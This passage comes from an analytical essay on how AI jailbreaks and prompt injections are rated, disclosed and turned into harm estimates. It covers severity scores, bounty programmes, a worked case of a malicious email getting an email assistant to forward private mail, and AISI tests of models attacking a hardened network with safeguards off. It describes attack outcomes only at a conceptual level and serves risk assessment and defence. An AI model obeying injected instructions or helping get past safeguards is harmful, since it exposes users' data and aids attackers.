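CNAS also proposes four axes, but it wants government agencies to do the rating. *Universality* and *diffusion* roughly match breadth and discoverability in CJS. *Unlocks* measures how dangerous the content is, with less weight for capabilities people can already get. *Depth* has no direct equivalent in CJS. It is lowest for a jailbreak that works for one exchange, higher for one that works over a conversation, and highest for one that lasts through a long agent task. Depth seems a useful addition for hacking, where an attack can take hundreds of steps. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's model card, AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend it to agent tasks.

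0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme for AI models, uses a score from 0 to 10. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

$$\text{JEF} = 10\,(0.25\,BV + 0.15\,BM + 0.3\,RT + 0.3\,FD)$$

*BV* and *BM* are the shares of vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, *RT* is how well it works across subjects, and *FD* is the quality of the harmful output. Each runs from 0 to 1.

A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on one of five vendors and one of ten models, scores 6.65. One that affects every vendor, model and subject but produces worthless output would score higher, at 7.0. 0DIN accepts only submissions that reach 70% in its tests, which should exclude the second kind. The example still shows the same weakness as in CJS, which is that when factors are added together, a high score on one can make up for a zero on another that the harm depends on.

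A jailbreak's ratings on the two scales can also move in opposite directions. If the jailbreak turns out to work on rival companies' models, its JEF score rises because more vendors are affected, but its CJS level could fall because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. JEF is better suited to deciding how many companies to warn, and CJS to estimating how much danger one model adds.

### Who should do the rating

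Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but objects to a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer one run by a body such as OWASP. The article's author helped found OWASP's AIVSS project. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* is more suspicious of Anthropic's motives, though it agrees that the jailbreak was minor.

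The conflict of interest will grow if governments act on the ratings. Anthropic wants the scale partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to intervene. If a CJS-4 rating could take a product off the market, a developer would have a very strong financial reason to assign a CJS-3 instead. A government may have its own motives, as Warner's question about the June order suggests, so having an agency assign the ratings doesn't guarantee a neutral result. Publishing the score on each axis, with the evidence for it, would help in either case because outsiders could challenge individual scores.

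Resilient Cyber also criticizes the criteria for ignoring where the model runs and what it can control there. This omission matters less for the attackers CJS mainly addresses, who connect a public model to their own tools. A scale without this information would be nearly useless for prompt injection, where the attacker exploits the victim's tools.

### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

People outside the company find many jailbreaks but usually have no say in how they are rated. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade reports by their own, often secret, rules, so one company may treat a jailbreak as critical while another hardly notices it. They also think companies are tempted to understate severity because they like to boast that their models withstood testing.

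Even the word "universal" has several meanings. FAR.AI used it for a jailbreak that worked on 54 of 72 requests in a single domain. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak for its model-safety bounty as one that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". A jailbreak that is universal by FAR.AI's standard could therefore fail to qualify for Anthropic's bounty.

It can also be hard to find the right place to send a report. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty and directs people to an email address. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. In October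 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both may be right about different cases, but even a company that can't fix a jailbreak quickly has reason to want to know about it.

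After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. It is unpaid, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the programme and want similar ones for other kinds of harm. They also support CJS and call on other developers to help extend the approach beyond hacking.

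Secrecy makes the ratings less accurate. Under a broad non-disclosure agreement, a researcher may not be free to tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Neither company then knows how widely the technique works, and a rater who doesn't know what rival models will do can't accurately set the baseline for capability gain. But publishing the technique in full gives it to attackers and raises its discoverability to the maximum.

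Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC. It would receive reports, grade them by one public standard, warn all affected companies at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited time. Until the clearinghouse exists, they want developers to publish their rules and let researchers appeal to an outside expert. A company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the decision would appear in published statistics.

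Researchers are also biased, since a higher rating can bring them more money and attention. This is another reason to use a grader who works for neither side. A group of university researchers took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers' willingness to respond.

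## From test results to estimated harm

Even if everyone agreed on how often an attack succeeds and how severe it is, they still couldn't say how much harm to expect. That also depends on how many people try the attack, what they gain from it, what the system is allowed to do, what other barriers attackers face, and how much the victim loses each time it succeeds. Most of these factors have little to do with the model, so testing it more thoroughly doesn't reveal them.

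### One model in two products

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* defines a deployment by six elements. The table compares these elements for two products that use the same model.

| Element | Public chatbot | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The same | The same |
| Context | What the user types | The user's request and strangers' emails |
| Data | Nothing private beyond the conversation | The whole mailbox |
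| Tools | None | Searching and sending mail |
| Authority | None outside the chat | Acts in the user's name |
| Human oversight | The user reads every answer | The user may never see what it sent |

An attacker's instruction to forward the salary email can lead to theft through the assistant but achieves nothing in the chatbot. A jailbreak that works half the time on the chatbot may therefore do less damage than an injection that works once in 300 attempts on the assistant.

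The survey rates a public chatbot without tools as medium priority and an email agent as high priority, based on the researchers' judgement. It argues that access to tools and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size. The survey also proposes a risk score based on exposure, how feasible an attack is, impact, the maturity of defences, and how well the company can reconstruct an incident. It doesn't specify how to combine these five factors, so the score works better as a checklist than as a formula.

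The medium rating for chatbots is also debatable. It fits a chatbot that might write something offensive, but if the model can give expert help with a weapon or a cyberattack, one jailbroken conversation could do far more harm than a stolen email, even though the chatbot has no tools.

### An estimate with ranges

The first section estimated the email assistant's annual losses by multiplying single numbers, but the estimate should use ranges to show its uncertainty. All the inputs below are invented, and each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

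| Input | Low | Middle | High | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack emails sent in a year | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 29% |
| Share that the assistant reads | 10% | 20% | 40% | 3% |
| Chance that an email it reads causes a theft | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7% |
| Share of thefts that lead to a loss | 2% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| Loss in those cases | $500 | $10,000 | $200,000 | 48% |

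The second input depends mostly on the spam filter. The fourth covers barriers that come after the theft, such as a bank stopping a fraudulent payment. It also covers cases where nobody can use the stolen messages.

With the middle values, the assistant reads 4,000 attack emails and forwards private messages 12 times. On average 1.2 of these thefts lead to a loss, so the expected loss is $12,000 a year.

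Multiplying all the low values gives $2, and multiplying all the high values gives $72 million. That range is too wide, because five independent inputs are very unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. If each input follows a log-normal distribution, the variances of the logarithms add up. Let *k<sub>i</sub>* be the factor between the middle of input *i*'s range and either end, which is 10 for the number of emails and 20 for the loss. The corresponding factor for the whole estimate is

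$$k = \exp\sqrt{\sum_i (\ln k_i)^2}$$

This gives a factor of 74, so the 90% range is about $160 to $890,000.

The loss per case contributes most to the uncertainty, followed by the number of emails. Knowing the exact loss would lower the factor from 74 to 22. If further testing revealed the exact chance that an email causes a theft, the factor would fall only to 64. Once a company has done a reasonable amount of testing, more of it hardly helps, but earlier testing helps more. A company that had never tested its assistant might know that chance only to within a factor of 30 either way, and the factor for the whole estimate would then be 216.

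Because the distribution has a long upper tail, its average is about $370,000, or 31 times the middle estimate. The true figure has only about a one in ten chance of being above this average. A company that wants to minimise its expected losses should use the average, but the average depends mostly on the upper ends of the ranges, which are the hardest to judge.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs are unrelated, but valuable mailboxes attract more attackers. If the logarithms of the number of emails and the loss had a correlation of 0.5, the 90% range would widen to between about $80 and $1.9 million.

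The number of emails also depends on whether attacks are profitable. Suppose an attacker gains $1,000 each time a theft leads to a loss. With the middle values, this happens once in about 17,000 emails, so each email earns the attacker an average of about 6 cents. If an email costs 3 cents to write and send, the attack is profitable. A defence that cuts the success rate by a factor of three makes it unprofitable, and attackers who send mail in bulk may give up. The harm they cause could then fall by much more than a factor of three. The same defence might not discourage someone who wants the terms of one particular merger and expects to make millions from them.

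### Asking experts what a test score means

Researchers have tried to estimate the harm from AI misuse in cyberattacks in a similar way. They consider attackers who use a model as a tool, so the problem is closer to a jailbreak than to the email assistant example.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a scenario in which a criminal group breaks into an S&P 500 company. The scenario has six components: the number of groups, their attempts per year, the chances of success at three stages, and the economic damage. The study covers only one of them, the chance that the group develops and deploys malware after gaining access through targeted phishing emails. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without help from a language model.

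The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes on the easiest task and 5.5 hours on the hardest. For each task, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its model could solve.

The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, nine took part and seven stayed to the end. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task to read a description, make a first estimate, discuss it within their group and revise it.

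For the easiest task, everyone's final estimate was between 25.5% and 30%. The hardest task split them:

| Group | Final estimates for the hardest task |
|---|---|
| A | 70%, 70%, 75% |
| B | 38%, 38% |

The paper summarises the effect of a model that can solve the whole benchmark as a success rate of 40–65%. The five final answers for the hardest task average 58%, but none of them falls in that range.

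The two groups disagreed about what the puzzles measure. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of how much a model would help with it. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this, and they recommend studies that directly measure how much people achieve with and without a model.

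The estimates also represent fewer than five independent opinions, because members of a group heard each other's arguments before giving their final answers. One expert in group B wrote that the discussion had changed which question to focus on. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate for each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

The experts were told to assume that the criminals could already use the model's full abilities, either by jailbreaking it or by having its weights. The success rate of a jailbreak therefore doesn't appear in their answers. To include it, let *a* be the chance that the criminals get this access, and *q* their chance of success if they do. Their overall chance is

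$$aq + (1-a) \cdot 25\%$$

With *q* at 58%, this is 42% if *a* is one half and 28% if *a* is one tenth, so good safeguards could remove most of the added risk. But a published attack success rate isn't the same as *a*, because a patient group can retry, and a group that fails with one company's model can switch to another. ASR@N is closer because it accounts for retries.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

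*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole attacks. It models nine scenarios, from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a state that spies on another. Each model estimates the expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

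To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. They assumed that an attacker must succeed at every step, so they multiplied the chances. Small changes in the chance of each step can therefore change the result a lot. For an attack with ten steps, the overall chance is 11% if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 35% if each has a 90% chance.

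They first estimated baseline risks without useful AI from crime statistics, case studies and security company reports, and a specialist reviewed each baseline. They then estimated the *uplift*, the increase in risk when attackers use AI, for the best AI available in late 2025 and for an AI that could do every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws.

Nine experts, out of 43 approached, estimated the uplift for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges, then revise them after a discussion. Repeating this for every scenario would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

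For the ransomware scenario, which had both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

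Risk rose with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The fall is partly an artefact of the language model's tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, because narrowing a skewed range lowers its average even if the best guess stays the same. For example, a log-normal estimate of $1 million that could be wrong by a factor of ten either way has an average of $2.7 million, but one that could be wrong by only a factor of two has an average of $1.1 million. Greater confidence alone can therefore make it look as if AI makes attacks less harmful.

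No single factor dominated the uncertainty in these models, whereas the loss dominated it in the email estimate because of the invented ranges. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the comparisons between scenarios more useful, and they hope that publishing figures will help experts see exactly where they disagree.

The estimates depend on judgement at almost every step. People chose the scenarios and the steps, filled gaps in the baseline, and decided what a benchmark score implies for a real attack. The benchmark scores themselves are measurements, and some of the baseline comes from records. The researchers also left improvements in defence out of the models and assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. They justify assuming unrestricted access by pointing out that even leading AI models remain prone to jailbreaking,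 but they expect limits on access to matter more as safeguards improve.

### The same jailbreak on a stronger model

Estimates of harm per success can go out of date within months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. Unlike the network in AISI's earlier test, this one had strong security controls and no planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research.

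Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In April, the first model to complete the earlier, easier test succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

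Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. Real attacks could be harder, because in the test OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' protections didn't work. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without a password. But Help Net Security notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* also quotes AISI as believing that the models can probably do more than the test showed.

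The size of the improvement depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the most difficult category. These gains are large, but less abrupt than a rise from 0% to 100%.

Because the safeguards were off, AISI's result shows what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak, but it doesn't show how hard the jailbreak would be. A risk estimate needs both, because a new model can be harder to jailbreak than its predecessor but more harmful once jailbroken. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts against one model and on 2% against its successor, but each success against the successor does 20 times as much harm. A developer who published only the success rates would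 appear to have made the model safer, because the rate fell by a factor of five, even though the expected harm per attempt rose by a factor of four.

A stronger model also changes how much an attacker should be willing to pay for a jailbreak. FAR.AI calculated a lower limit of $14,200 for the cost of a GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreak. If an attacker paid that amount and used the jailbreak against 100 networks, it would add $142 to the cost of each attack, which is less than the $168 for a median run in AISI's test. The price would be a more serious obstacle if the company closed the attacker's account after the first few attacks.

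The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include both studies by Murray and colleagues. The highest level in their December 2025 models is an AI that can do all the tasks in two benchmarks, and a model that breaks into a hardened network by itself may already exceed that level. AISI had wrongly expected that no public model would complete the test in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. This is a reason for caution about expert forecasts, including those of people who build the tests.

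Diario TI also reports that the centre's Peter Haigh expects models with downloadable weights to reach this level during 2027. If he is right, attackers will be able to remove those models' safeguards, so jailbreak success rates against hosted models will matter much less for this kind of harm.

### What incident records leave out

Records of real attacks could replace some of the judgement in these estimates, but they are incomplete in ways that are hard to correct. Estimating a success rate requires data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, but Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes. They also found that victims may stay silent to protect their reputation and can report only the attacks they notice.

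The middle estimate for the email assistant is 12 thefts a year. If users notice one theft in ten, and one in five of those becomes public, the public will hear of 0.24 thefts a year on average, and there is a 79% chance that a year passes without a public report. A year without reports is therefore almost as likely for this assistant as for a safe one.

Large thefts are also more likely to become public. Suppose 90% of thefts cost $100 and 10% cost $100,000. If 2% of the small thefts and 20% of the large ones become public, the average loss in the public records is about $53,000, while the true average is about $10,000. Multiplying the true number of thefts by the recorded average would therefore overestimate the total loss by a factor of five. The losses in the records add up to about a fifth of the true total, because the records contain fewer than 4% of the thefts.

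Even a well-publicised attack may be hard to use as evidence of the risk from jailbreaks. Engadget mentions an AI-powered hack that disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. An analyst would have to know which model the attackers used, whether they had to get past its refusals, and whether they could have done the same without the model.

The survey recommends that companies log the model version, the documents the model retrieved, its tool calls and the user's approvals. The assistant's developers could then search the log for messages the assistant sent soon after reading a stranger's email, and find thefts that users had missed. Without such a log, a company may say that nobody has exploited a flaw only because it had no way to detect an attack.

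### Can an insurer price the losses?

Insurers face the same problem. They can set a premium from past claims if the claims are numerous and next year resembles last year. But attacks on language models have produced few claims, and the models' abilities can change greatly between annual renewals.

Shared software also makes it possible for many customers to suffer losses at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, it should expect to pay $1 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only about $315,000, so a moderate reserve is enough. But if all the customers use the same email assistant, one well-written malicious email might work against all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that nobody claims and a 1% chance that everyone does, at a cost of $100 million. The expected payment is still $1 million,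 but a small insurer could go bankrupt.

An insurer can still sell a policy by capping the payout, excluding some kinds of attack or charging extra for the uncertainty. The premium would then reflect the insurer's caution and the policy's terms as well as the risk, so it would be a poor estimate of that risk. An insurer could also require customers to limit what the assistant may do, which would make the size of a claim easier to predict.

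### Limiting what a compromised model can do

A company that can't estimate the chance of an attack well can still try to make the attack harmless. The survey recommends placing controls outside the model wherever possible, because such controls don't depend on how the model responds to hostile text. Examples include giving an agent only the tools it needs for the current task, restricting where it can send data, and asking a person to approve any action that can't be undone.

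If the email assistant could send mail only to addresses that the user has approved, a stranger's email could not make it forward messages to the stranger. This would be true whether attackers sent 2,000 emails or 200,000, and whether the model obeyed one in 1,000 or all of them, so the company would not need to know most of the inputs in the estimate. It would still have to check that the restriction works and look for other ways messages could leak, such as through an approved contact's account that an attacker has taken over.

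Murray and colleagues argue for quantitative risk estimates because, without them, a developer can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is sufficient. They point out that the nuclear and aviation industries also moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment and improved their methods over decades. The comparison is encouraging, but language models, unlike reactors, gain new abilities every few months and often fail because of opponents who study their safeguards.

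Restrictions also cost money, so a company needs some estimate of the harm to decide whether they are worth it. Suppose the email company considers asking users to approve every message, and expects to lose $20,000 a year from customers who find this annoying. Suppose also that the step stops 95% of thefts, since some users will approve without reading. If the company uses the middle estimate of $12,000 a year, the step would save $11,400, which is less than it costs. If the company uses the average of $370,000, the step would save about $350,000 and would clearly be worth it. The decision depends on the rare, expensive thefts, which the company knows least about.

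A company in this position would gain more from looking for a less disruptive restriction than from refining the estimate. It could require approval only when the assistant writes to a new address. Most ordinary mail would then go out without interruption, and users who see few requests are more likely to read them. This restriction would prevent nearly as much loss as requiring approval every time, so the company could choose it without knowing whether the expected loss is $12,000 or $370,000. Estimates are still useful for comparing the two restrictions, because many of the uncertain inputs are the same for both and cancel out.

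Developers have less to restrict with jailbreaks, because the harm comes from the chatbot's explanation of an attack, which they can't take back. The closest equivalent restriction is to limit who can use the most capable models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. This also keeps the model from people who would use it for defence, so a developer still has to judge how much harm wider access would cause.
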